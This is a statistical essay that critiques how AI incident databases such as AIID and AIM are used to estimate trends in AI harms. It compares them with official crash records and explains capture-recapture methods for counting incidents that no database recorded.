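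Using a fixed group of contributors also doesn't correct for changes in the press. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the same contributors will find more incidents without working any harder. An analyst could follow a fixed set of newspapers in AIM and count their technology reporters each year, although not all of those reporters investigate harm.

Above all, these databases lack repeated observation. AIID has an average of about four reports per incident, but they can't be treated as separate visits because newspapers follow one another's stories, so a second article is often a result of the first. An incident that nobody reported has no entry at all, so it can't be used to estimate how often incidents are missed. In the equivalent of a pond survey, a team would regularly check the same 100 companies' systems for the same list of harms and publish what it found at every company,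 including those with no problems. The repeat visits would also have to be close together. If the team found a fault in March but not in June, the company might have fixed it, and the model would then underestimate the team's ability to find faults.

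## Do trends from news-based databases match better records where both exist?

Of all AI harms, driverless-car crashes come closest to having a complete official count. A company that tests these cars on California's public roads must report any collision involving property damage, injury or death to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, according to *AVOID* (2023), which describes a dataset of driverless-car crashes. Companies must also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues checked whether AIID alone would have shown the same pattern as these reports. It mostly did not, but AIID had so few incidents that a close match was unlikely.

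### The California comparison

AIID had 75 driverless-car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and none at all in 57% of the months. The comparison starts in January 2019. From then on, AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV had between 0 and 22 collisions. (The researchers put the length of this period at 85 months, but their dates span only 74. They also write that every month had at least one collision, which contradicts the zero.)

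The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one series accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. To check whether slow news coverage could explain the weak correlation, Abraham and colleagues shifted AIID's series by up to six months in either direction. The best fit, with AIID two months behind, had a correlation of 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result. It isn't obvious why slow coverage should matter, since AIID's series dates incidents by when they happened.

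The researchers also assigned each month to one of six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on how far the month's count lies from the average and on whether counts have been rising over three months. AIID and the DMV data led to the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is:

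**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

That is very low, but partly because of how the labels are defined. A month without AIID incidents always gets the label "no evidenced occurrence", which the DMV data never received, so the sources could not agree in the 46 months when AIID had no incidents. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The labels are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. Raising one threshold to 0.5 standard deviations moved 26 months of AIID's full series from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated", presumably because a month with exactly one incident falls just below the new threshold.

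Finally, an algorithm looked for months in which the average level of each series shifted.

| Month of the break | AIID incidents | DMV collisions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | No | Yes |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | No | Yes |
| October 2022 | Yes | No |
| August 2023 | No | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Abraham and colleagues think the breaks that AIID missed probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and Cruise's suspension of operations in October 2023. The August 2023 break came slightly before the suspension, but when they examined Cruise's collisions separately, the break's timing matched it.

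The two shared breaks may be stronger evidence that the trends match than the researchers suggest. If the algorithm had placed AIID's three breaks at random, the chance of two falling in the same months as DMV breaks would be about 1%. However, one of the shared breaks, November 2024, is so near the end of both series that the algorithm had little data after it, so only the other match is convincing.

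### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues used the DMV's mileage figures to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. AIID had 39 incidents in that period and companies drove 23.4 million miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. The researchers take this to suggest that the spread of driverless cars, rather than greater danger per mile, determines how many incidents AIID records.

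That may be right, but the p-value for the falling rate is 0.274, which means that a slope at least this steep would turn up more than a quarter of the time if the rate had not really changed. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.019, so these data can't rule out a rising rate.

The numerator and denominator don't match well either, because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles come only from California. Even within California, a driverless car's permit affects which official records cover it. To study San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) had to combine mileage from the state's utilities regulator with federal crash reports. If a company moved its cars from testing to commercial service, its miles and crashes could disappear from the DMV's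 testing records even if the cars drove as much and crashed as often as before.

The direction of AIID's trend depends on how it is calculated. One model, fitted to the whole series from 2014, shows incidents rising by 44% every 37 months, with a p-value of 0.007. A straight line through the same counts has nearly the same slope, but its reported p-value is 0.775, and the two p-values are unlikely to both be correct. When the researchers dated incidents by when reports appeared, the trend was downward.

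### How well could AIID have done?

Suppose AIID were an ideal sample of California's collisions, recording each one with a constant probability of 8%, and the DMV received an average of ten reports a month with a standard deviation of five. AIID would gain an average of 0.8 incidents a month, about as many as it really does, and on average its trend would be right. Yet the correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.42, because chance has a large effect on counts of zero, one or two. If the DMV's standard deviation were three, the correlation would be about 0.27.

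With 85 months of data, the 95% confidence interval around the observed correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.33. AIID probably did worse than an ideal sample, but we can't be sure it did much worse.

Monthly correlation is also an odd way to test a trend, because two series could both double over six years and still match poorly from month to month. Annual totals would be a fairer comparison, but AIID has only about ten driverless-car incidents a year, so the count would have to roughly double from one year to the next before chance became an unlikely explanation.

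The sources also count different things. The DMV's files include damage as minor as a dented bumper, which rarely makes the news. AIID's 75 incidents include some involving Teslas that a human was supervising. The three with the highest severity rating include a problem with the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. The fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 received lower ratings, apparently because the scale measures effects on national security and society rather than injuries.

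This comparison did not use inverse-probability weights. Giving every AIID incident the same weight would not have changed the correlation, since multiplying a series by a constant does not affect its correlation with another series. Useful weights would have to differ between minor and serious crashes, or between famous and obscure companies, and change over time as press interest changed. The California result is a good reason to distrust monthly AIID counts and these particular adjustments to them, but it does not show whether weighting would help.

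### Would experts read the records better?

Abraham and colleagues propose expert panels that would judge what phase a risk has reached, much as public-health officials used late and incomplete case counts to do during the Covid-19 pandemic. An expert can read the reports behind an incident count and notice, for instance, that a company has just started driving in a new city.

To show how this might work, the researchers interpreted AIID's reports themselves. They left out Teslas and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect miles driven. From the reports they picked out three turning points:

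- Waymo's first recorded incident, in February 2016
- a Cruise crash in June 2022, which showed that a competitor had arrived
- the October 2023 crash that led Cruise to leave the market

They write that these events revealed two of the shifts in the DMV data that matter most for policy, and conclude that someone who knows the field can make "grounded declarations of incident risk".

There is no sign that the researchers made this reading blind to the known history. They did not convene a panel, and their paper already contained the DMV data and its breaks. They avoided companies' safety reports, but anyone who follows the industry knows what happened to Cruise, so we can't tell whether they got the right dates from AIID or from memory. The match is also loose, since the nearest DMV breaks came six months before the June 2022 crash and two months before the October 2023 crash.

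The assumption about safety is a bigger problem, because it rules out much of what a regulator would want to know. If a faulty software update had doubled the number of crashes per mile, anyone reasoning this way would have attributed the extra incidents to more driving. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

Expert judgement could still prove useful, and it would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could give experts AIID's records of a harm whose official history they don't know, ask them to date any changes, and compare their answers with the official figures. A second group of experts would answer without AIID's records. If both groups did equally well, the database would have added nothing to what experts already know.

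### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has required companies to report certain crashes nationwide since 2021. No published study appears to have compared AIID's trend with these reports, but AIID contains far fewer incidents. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 federal reports for 2024 of crashes that involved automated driving and caused injury or property damage. AIID has about ten driverless-car incidents a year, or about one for every 50 of those reports.

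For this question, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm directly from the federal reports instead of using the incident databases. They then gave the result one of four trajectory labels.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The researchers call a trajectory unclassifiable if they can't establish either direction with enough confidence. Driverless car crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The researchers label this trajectory "Mitigating" and give that label a weight of 91%.

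The 2025 mileage is the weaker part of this calculation. The researchers estimated that Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles in total by the end of 2025, and divided by Waymo's share of the industry. That share is the average of two figures, one of which (68%) is Waymo's share of crash reports. Using it as a share of miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars. If the researchers had used 68% alone, the industry's 2025 mileage would be about 137 million and the crash rate about 7.5, still lower than in 2024.

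The crash count also has a break. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), companies had to report all crashes involving automated driving until 16 June 2025. Since then, they have not had to report a minor crash if another vehicle hit theirs and they expect no more than $1,000 in damage. The new rule also removed most duplicate reports by different companies. Both changes lower the 2025 total relative to 2024, and Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for them.

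The new rule probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. For the crash rate to have stayed at 9.4, companies would have had to report about 1,760 crashes in 2025 under the old rule. If crashes were spread evenly over the year, about three-quarters of the crashes after 16 June would have to be missing from the data. If mileage was only 137 million, only about 38% would have to be missing. The rate probably did fall, but 91% confidence seems too high.

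Compulsory reports also miss some incidents. For cars that only assist a human driver, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data learns of more crashes and reports more, even if its cars are no more dangerous. NHTSA cautions against assuming that the data are statistically representative of all crashes. It also doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles travel, so *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the reports are valuable for monitoring but can't support safety comparisons without a separate model of exposure.

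### Chatbots and self-harm

No agency counts harmful chatbot conversations, so the databases can only be compared with an estimate that Mengesha and colleagues built from company data. In that estimate, harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, entries about such conversations grew sixfold in AIID and almost tenfold in AIM.

Both databases appear to have greatly exaggerated the growth, but AIID's counts were only two and 12, so the 95% confidence interval for its growth runs from about 1.3-fold to 27-fold, which includes 1.7. Mengesha and colleagues' rule is also that their software should report no trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either period, and AIID had only two for 2024.

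We can largely reproduce their estimate. From figures for ChatGPT's users, its share of web traffic to AI sites and the proportion of its users who are American, they estimate that 34 million people in the US used chatbots each week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiply these numbers by OpenAI's 0.15% and by the share of replies that fell short, which drops from 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October. If the number of users rose steadily during 2025, three of the months look like this:

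| | Weekly US users | Relevant conversations in the month | Share falling short | Harmful conversations in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 165 million | 1.1 million | 60% | 640,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

The monthly figures for 2025 add up to about 12 million relevant conversations and 4 million harmful ones, in line with the published totals. But on these assumptions, the monthly figures show a different trend from the annual ones, with harmful conversations falling by about 80% between July and December 2025 and ending the year no more common than in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

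They label this trajectory "Mitigating" as well, because exposure tripled while harm per conversation fell. Most of the inputs hardly affect that label. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying relevant conversations by the share of replies that fell short, so harm per conversation is that share, which fell from 60% in 2024 to an average of 33% in 2025. The 0.15% cancels out if it stayed constant, and an error in the number of users matters only if it changes how much weight each month gets. The label therefore depends on whether chatbot use grew, which is hardly in doubt, and whether replies improved.

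The evidence that replies improved comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company warns that it chose test conversations likely to go wrong, and that error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It repeats this warning in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations could therefore be much too high. If real replies fell short a tenth as often as test replies in both years, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the growth and the label would be the same.

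The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction in bad replies. When clinicians compared the October 2025 model with GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations about self-harm, they found 52% fewer bad replies, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimates that bad replies fell by 65% in real use. In the two self-harm tests in OpenAI's addendum, unsafe replies fell by about 45%, but those tests compare only the August and October versions of GPT-5.

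If the clinicians' 52% is right and applies from August 2025, then 43% of that year's relevant conversations (about 5 million) went badly, instead of 33%, and the label is still "Mitigating". The label would still be correct even if other companies' chatbots, with perhaps 35% of users, kept failing 60% of the time, which would bring the 2025 average to about 49%. It would be wrong if OpenAI's tests improved while real conversations did not, for example because the company had trained its models on problems very similar to the test cases.

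Under the researchers' assumptions about uncertainty, their model gives about an 82% chance that exposure rose and harm per conversation fell ("Mitigating"), and a 14% chance that both rose. The published weight for "Mitigating" is only 59% because the researchers discount these probabilities according to how clearly the evidence points in one direction, and move the difference to "unclassifiable".

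The 82% is probably too low under the model's own assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues draw the errors in harm and exposure independently, although they calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of conversations, they overestimated harm by the same factor, and the error cancels. Allowing for this while keeping their overall uncertainty about harm raises the probability to about 91%. These figures depend on uncertainty ranges that the researchers chose by judgement.

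### Deepfakes and the limits of robustness

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no official record to compare with AIID. They took 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusted them for Google searches and the availability of deepfake tools, and looked for breaks in what remained. They found that the risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, a period they labelled "endemic unmitigated".

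They then varied several modelling choices, including how quickly old tools lose their influence, how much random variation to allow, and how strong the evidence for a break must be. Each time, they found a quiet early period and a riskier later one, and they consider the result robust enough to be a "defensible diagnostic input".

Some of this robustness is weaker than it sounds. The researchers report that the classification stays the same for any risk threshold between −0.05 and +0.43 standard deviations. Those limits are the average levels of the highest early segment and the later one, so any threshold between them necessarily separates the two segments. The timing is less stable than the classification. The main break fell in September 2021 or February 2022 when the researchers changed how fast tools lose influence, and dividing the series more finely puts the jump in January 2023.

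The explanation for the date is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of easy face-swapping tools, including one called Roop, but elsewhere in the paper they say Roop set off a "viral explosion" in 2023. The label also depends on which version of their scheme they apply, since the same 43 months become "endemic mitigated" when they use six phases instead of three.

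More fundamentally, all the variations use the same AIID records. If submitters began looking harder for deepfakes in 2022, all the variations could show a break that year even if the amount of harm had not changed.

Even less evidence supports the paper's policy findings. Abraham and colleagues report that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and take this as evidence that action by platforms can work. They compared the three months before the update with the three months after. AIID was gaining about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so the comparison probably rests on one or two incidents.

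Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors allow a rough outside check. Mengesha and colleagues found six AIID entries about such arrests in 2022 and six in 2024. A list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union has two cases for each of those years, so neither source shows a change between them. The agreement isn't very informative, because the list is also limited to cases that reached the courts or the press.

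Entries for cyberattacks on large financial firms rose from one to two in AIID and from three to four in AIM between the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, which compiles data on security breaches, recorded 40% more breaches across the financial sector, but its count for large firms fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this fall came mainly from changes in who contributes data to Verizon. If so, Verizon's data has much the same problem as AIID's, because its counts can change with reporting even when the number of incidents doesn't.

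The closest match is for investment scams that use deepfakes. AIID's entries rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, a factor of 1.6, and complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, a factor of 1.5. But most of those complaints don't mention AI, and the FBI first published a separate section on AI for 2025, so there is no earlier AI figure to compare. The FBI's figures also depend on victims reporting fraud, and by one estimate only about 5% of people who fall for mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. With so few entries, AIID's figures are compatible with anything from a 19% fall to a threefold rise, so the match could easily be luck.

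## Can overlap between databases show how many incidents all of them missed?

Most AI harms have no official record to serve as a benchmark. But several databases cover the same kinds of harm, and each has incidents that the others lack. If two databases collect incidents independently, analysts can use the number that appear in both to estimate how many both missed. Statisticians call this capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching animals, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many marked animals they catch again.

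### The two-list formula

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of incidents in the two databases, m the number that appear in both, and N the unknown total. If the second database is no likelier to contain an incident because the first one has it, it should contain the same share of the first database's incidents as of all incidents:

**m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N, so N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m**

Suppose 10,000 harmful events happen in a year and the press covers 1,000 of them. One database independently catches 30% of the covered events and another catches 40%, so they hold 300 and 400 records, with 120 in common. The formula gives 300 × 400 ÷ 120 = 1,000, the number the press covered. The two databases hold 580 different incidents, so the formula correctly implies that both missed 420 incidents that were in the news. The overlap contains no information about the other 9,000 events because they had no chance of reaching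 either database.

The formula therefore corrects only for incidents that the press covered but the databases missed. This could still help with trends. Suppose that events and press coverage stay the same the next year, but submitters search harder and the databases catch 450 and 600 incidents, with 270 in common. The number of distinct incidents recorded rises by 34%, from 580 to 780, while the formula still gives 1,000. But if the press doubled its coverage to 2,000 of the 10,000 events, the formula would give 2,000, although no more harm had occurred.

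### What makes the estimate too high or too low

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, that every incident has the same chance of entering a given list, and that analysts match records correctly. It also assumes a closed population, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents. The table shows what happens to the estimate of 1,000 when one of these assumptions fails.

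| Problem | First list | Second list | In common | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 400 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Both databases follow the same news outlets | 300 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Each database follows outlets the other ignores | 300 | 400 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Matching misses 30 true pairs | 300 | 400 | 90 | 1,333 |
| Matching joins 30 false pairs | 300 | 400 | 150 | 800 |
| The second list has 100 entries outside the first list's definition | 300 | 500 | 120 | 1,250 |

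Shared sources are probably the biggest problem with using overlap between AI incident databases to estimate how many incidents they all missed. A story that runs in hundreds of newspapers is likely to reach AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, while one in a single local paper may reach none of them. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimate is too low.

Unequal chances of being recorded usually have the same effect, even if neither database draws on the other. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 covered incidents are prominent and each database catches 80% of those, but only 10% of the 800 obscure ones. Each database has 240 incidents, with 136 in common, and the formula gives about 424 instead of 1,000. An analyst who could tell the two kinds apart would get 160 × 160 ÷ 128 = 200 prominent incidents and 80 × 80 ÷ 8 = 800 obscure ones, which is correct. The assumption of equal chances therefore only has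 to hold within each group, but the analyst has to know what the groups are.

Differing definitions push the estimate up, because entries that only one database would accept, such as AIAAIC's controversies, can never match. Duplicates in AIM also push it up if they inflate AIM's total without adding matches. An analyst can reduce both errors by removing duplicates and then keeping only incidents that both databases would accept.

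These errors can be hard to notice. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on the actions of an AI agent working through queues of tickets. Three logs recorded the actions, and a separate ledger counted all of them, so the true number was known. Theodoro then simulated the loss of some log records. With exact matching, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true count in about 95% of simulations, as they should. When Theodoro matched records by what the action had done, the figure fell to 89% for office tasks and 40% for infrastructure tasks.

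Dependence between the logs made the estimates even less reliable. In one test, Theodoro made two logs lose more of the actions that the third log could not record. When that loss was a fifth higher, only 19% of the intervals contained the true count. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst with only the logs would have had no sign of the problem.

### Three or more lists

With a third list, an analyst can measure some of the dependence between the first two. Suppose the third list is of AI court cases, and the 1,000 incidents fall into the groups below.

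| | In both databases | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In court filings | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Not in court filings | 160 | 80 | 160 | Unknown |

The databases have 300 and 400 incidents, with 200 in common, so the two-list formula estimates a total of 600. But the court filings show that the databases are not independent. Among court cases in the first database, 40 are in the second and 20 are not, a ratio of 2. Among court cases missing from the first database, 40 are in the second and 100 are not, a ratio of 0.4. Outside court, the ratio for incidents in the first database is also 2. If the same pattern holds there, the ratio for incidents missing from the first database is also 0.4. The second database has 160 of those incidents, so another 400 are in neither database. Adding these 400 to the 500 incidents in the databases and the 100 found only in court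 filings gives the correct total of 1,000.

Statisticians usually write this as a log-linear model. Let A, B and C be 1 if an incident is on the corresponding list and 0 if it isn't:

**log(expected number) = μ + aA + bB + cC + dAB + eAC + fBC**

The terms d, e and f allow for dependence between each pair of lists. The estimate for incidents on no list is exp(μ). Leaving out a term for ABC amounts to assuming that the dependence between two lists is the same whether or not an incident is on the third.

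The data can't test that assumption, because the model's seven coefficients fit the seven observed numbers exactly. If the dependence between the two databases were twice as strong outside court, there would be 800 missing incidents instead of 400, but the seven observed numbers would be the same. More lists allow more complicated models, but every model needs some assumption about the incidents that no list contains. Some statisticians set a limit on how strong the dependence could be and report a range of estimates, much like the bounds on changes in recording.

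### How much do AIID, AIM and AIAAIC overlap?

No published count of the overlap between any two of these databases seems to exist. Several research teams have pooled them, but a team can remove duplicates without counting them. Jiao and colleagues, for example, removed duplicates from their collection of child-related incidents and assigned each incident to one source, so their totals don't show how many incidents were in two databases.

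Allmendinger and colleagues come closest. They used language models to group records from all three databases, and when an AIM record duplicated one from AIID or AIAAIC, they merged it into the existing incident. Of their 9,001 incidents, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined, and the other 6,129 came from AIM. An analyst still needs to know how many of those 2,872 were also in AIM. If 1,500 were, AIM had 7,629 of the incidents, and the two-list formula gives about 14,600 in total. If 500 were, the formula gives about 38,100. The researchers have released their data, so an analyst may be able to find the number. Even then, the formula would estimate only how many incidents the press covered, and the estimate would probably be too low because the databases share sources.

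For a single type of harm, the numbers can be too small to use. After Mengesha and colleagues removed general stories and duplicates, AIID had six individual cases of chatbot-related self-harm for 2025 and AIM had three. If all three AIM cases were also in AIID, the formula would give a total of six. If two were, it would give nine, and if only one was, 18. If none were, it would divide by zero and give no estimate.

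### Can software match the records?

Matching is difficult because few pairs of records describe the same incident. In the earlier example, comparing 300 records with 400 produces 120,000 pairs, of which only 120 are true matches. If software wrongly matched just 0.1% of the other pairs, it would add about 120 false matches, which would double the apparent overlap and halve the estimated total from 1,000 incidents to 500. Most pairs are easy to reject, such as a robotaxi crash and a fake celebrity photograph, but two school deepfake cases in the same month could look very similar.

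*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested software to help AIID's editors, who still matched new reports to incidents by hand. Using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, the software ranked existing incidents by how similar their text was to each report. Models that represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers did best, and using full descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. This could save editors a lot of time, but every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database. To match AIID with AIM, software would also have to recognise when a record has no counterpart, and mistakes in doing so would directly change the measured overlap.

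*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to decide which reports cover the same incident. It collects news in several languages along with records from AIID and AIAAIC. A language model extracts facts from each report, such as who was involved and which AI system they used. For each report, the software then finds the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by the extracted facts. A model trained on AIID and AIAAIC data estimates whether each pair describes the same incident, and a final step groups the pairs conservatively. This caution is sensible for building a dataset, because one false match can join two unrelated groups of reports. In capture-recapture, however, it could leave true matches apart and make the estimated total too high.

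Dates are of limited help in matching incidents between databases. Allmendinger and colleagues could find when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents and had to use the database's own date for the rest. In a year-by-year comparison, an incident from December 2025 that reached the news in January could count towards 2025 in AIID and 2026 in AIM, and the match would be missed.

Shared identifiers would make matching much easier. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed incident numbers that also name the organisation that issued them, so that other databases could refer to an AIID incident unambiguously. The databases would still need a shared definition of a single incident. If AIID has one record for an investigation of a dozen crashes and AIM has a record for each crash, the records cannot be matched one to one.

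### Counting deaths

Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate several kinds of deaths that governments fail to count, and disputes over the estimates have often centred on dependence between the lists.

In 2015, an assessment for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared the bureau's list of arrest-related deaths with the FBI's list of homicides by police and used the overlap to estimate how many killings both had missed. Kristian Lum and Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that the true number was probably higher. Both lists relied heavily on police departments, and a department that failed to report a death to one programme might well fail to report it to the other. Two lists can't show how strong this dependence is, so Lum and Ball used lists of killings in other countries to find a plausible range.

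Justin Feldman and colleagues later compared two lists with less in common, death certificates and the *Guardian*'s count of people killed by US police. They found that the newspaper had recorded most of the deaths, while the official death statistics had misclassified more than half. For severe harms that happen in public, a list based largely on news can therefore be more complete than an official one.

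Ball has also used the method on wars. For Kosovo in 1999, he and his colleagues combined four lists of killings and compared the timing of the killings with the movement of refugees. The argument he presented at Slobodan Milošević's trial depended on when killings rose and fell, as well as on how many there were. Using data from Syria, Megan Price and Ball have since warned that groups documenting deaths may miss more of them when violence gets worse, so recorded deaths could stay flat while actual deaths rise.

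Where lists barely overlap, the choice of estimation method can change the conclusion, as a dispute over deaths in Peru's internal conflict shows. Ball and others estimated those deaths for the country's truth commission in 2003. Most organisations had recorded few killings by the Shining Path guerrillas, so the team estimated those indirectly, by subtracting other killings from a combined total. They concluded that Shining Path had killed more people than the state had. In 2019, the economist Silvio Rendón estimated the guerrillas' killings directly from the same lists, reached a lower total and concluded that the state had killed more. Ball and Daniel Manrique-Vallier rejected the reanalysis. Analysts could face a similar choice between direct and indirect estimates for AI harms that only one database covers well.

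The most recent large application is *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026). It uses a United Nations database of 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. The database names the sources for each incident, so the researchers could sort the incidents into four lists by type of source. The UN or another international organisation was a source for 72% of the incidents, the media for 30%, charities or similar groups for 17% and governments for 11%.

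Their model assumes several hidden types of incident, with the lists independent within each type. For example, a large fishing boat that sinks near Italy may have a high chance of appearing on every list, and a small dinghy that sinks off Libya a low chance of appearing on any. The model estimates the types and the number of deaths in each from the data. Its 95% intervals are 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths, so the database would contain 53% to 72% of incidents. The chance of being recorded rose from a little over 60% for incidents with few deaths to about 75% for larger ones.

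Zens and Sigman tried 12 combinations of lists and time periods, and most gave similar results. The main exception was when they split government sources into two lists. Some combinations of lists then had only one or two incidents, and the interval for deaths rose to between 34,060 and 45,075. They acknowledge that no such check can test the assumption about unseen incidents. If journalists repeat official reports even within one type of incident, the estimates are too low.

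Another problem is that all four lists come from one database, whose staff may not have noted every source. Zens and Sigman suggest that unrecorded sources would probably make their estimate of missing incidents too low. With the two-list formula, however, unrecorded sources can make the estimate too high. Suppose the lists of 300 and 400 share 120 incidents, but staff noted only one source for 60 of these, leaving out each list 30 times. The lists shrink to 270 and 370 with 60 in common, and the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,665. Zens and Sigman's model is more complicated, so the direction of the error is uncertain, but I would not treat their estimate as a safe minimum.

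The same approach would be possible with AIID, because its reports include court filings, academic papers and social media posts as well as news, but it would have the same weakness. The prolific submitter quoted in *From Incidents to Insights* stopped looking for articles about an incident once new ones added nothing interesting, so a missing court filing in AIID is poor evidence that nobody sued.

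### Lists that don't start with a newspaper

An analyst can estimate the number of incidents that the press never covered only if at least one list can include them. Suppose insurers receive claims for 2,000 of the 10,000 events in the first example, whether or not the press covers them. A news-based database of 400 incidents would then share about 80 with the insurers' records, and the formula would give 400 × 2,000 ÷ 80 = 10,000.

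| List | How an incident can enter without press coverage | Why it may still depend on the press | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | A victim sues | Reporters read lawsuits, and coverage attracts plaintiffs | Harms too small or too hard to prove |
| Insurance claims | A policyholder asks for payment | Publicity may prompt claims | Uninsured harms |
| Complaints to regulators | A victim or employee complains | News stories tell people where to complain | Harms that victims don't connect to AI |
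| Company logs | Software flags a conversation or failure | Companies may search for cases like those in the news | Harm that happens outside the product |

Court filings are probably the easiest source to start with. Paeth and colleagues mention an existing Database of AI Litigation, and the OECD has said it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM. For capture-recapture, AIM would have to record every source that contained each incident, because merging the rulings into one list would lose the overlap.

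Company logs could contain far more cases. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), AI providers already use automated classifiers to screen their systems' inputs and outputs, but no single organisation can see every sign of harm. A log may record a chatbot's dangerous advice but not whether anyone followed it. Matching that conversation to a news story about an unnamed teenager could also be impossible without personal data.

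Adding an independent source can greatly improve the estimate. In a live test by Theodoro, outages interrupted two of the logs at the same time. With only those two logs, the interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which the outages did not affect, raised that to 269. Two news-based databases have a similar problem, since both miss any incident that no newspaper covers.

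None of these lists would include a harm that nobody noticed. A small list may also overlap too little with the others to give a reliable estimate. If AIID had 300 of 10,000 incidents and court filings had 100, independent lists would share about three. By chance they could share one or five instead, which would change the estimate to 30,000 or 6,000.

### What a trend would need

Measuring a trend requires a separate estimate for each period, made with the same definitions, types of list and matching method. Each period also needs enough overlap between the lists. In the insurance example, with 80 incidents in common, chance would typically move the estimate by about 10%. Two such estimates would typically differ by about 14% even if the true number of incidents had not changed, so an analyst could not confidently detect a rise of much less than 30%.

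The dependence between the lists also has to stay about the same. Let k be the actual overlap divided by the overlap that independent lists would have. The true total is then k times the formula's estimate, so:

**growth in incidents = growth in the estimate × (k in year 2 ÷ k in year 1)**

If k is 2 in both years, each estimate is half the true total, but the trend is correct. Suppose the number of incidents stays at 10,000 but reporters start searching court records for AI stories. More lawsuits reach the news-based database, and k rises from 2 to 4. The estimate falls from 5,000 to 2,500, and an analyst who assumed constant dependence would conclude that incidents had halved. A third list in each period could help detect the change, if reporters had not started searching that list too.

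## What data would make weighting possible?

To weight AI incidents and work out whether AI is becoming safer, an analyst needs three kinds of data that the public databases lack.

| Missing data | What they would show | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| A reference sample of incidents | How likely each type of incident is to be recorded | Compulsory crash reports, surveys of victims, audits of company logs |
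| A measure of exposure | Whether each use is getting safer | Miles driven, numbers of users or conversations |
| A record of reporting effort | Whether people are looking harder | Search diaries, repeat searches of newspapers |

Reporting effort is probably the easiest of these to measure. AIID could ask its regular contributors to record when they searched, which sources they used and how long they spent, including for searches that found nothing.

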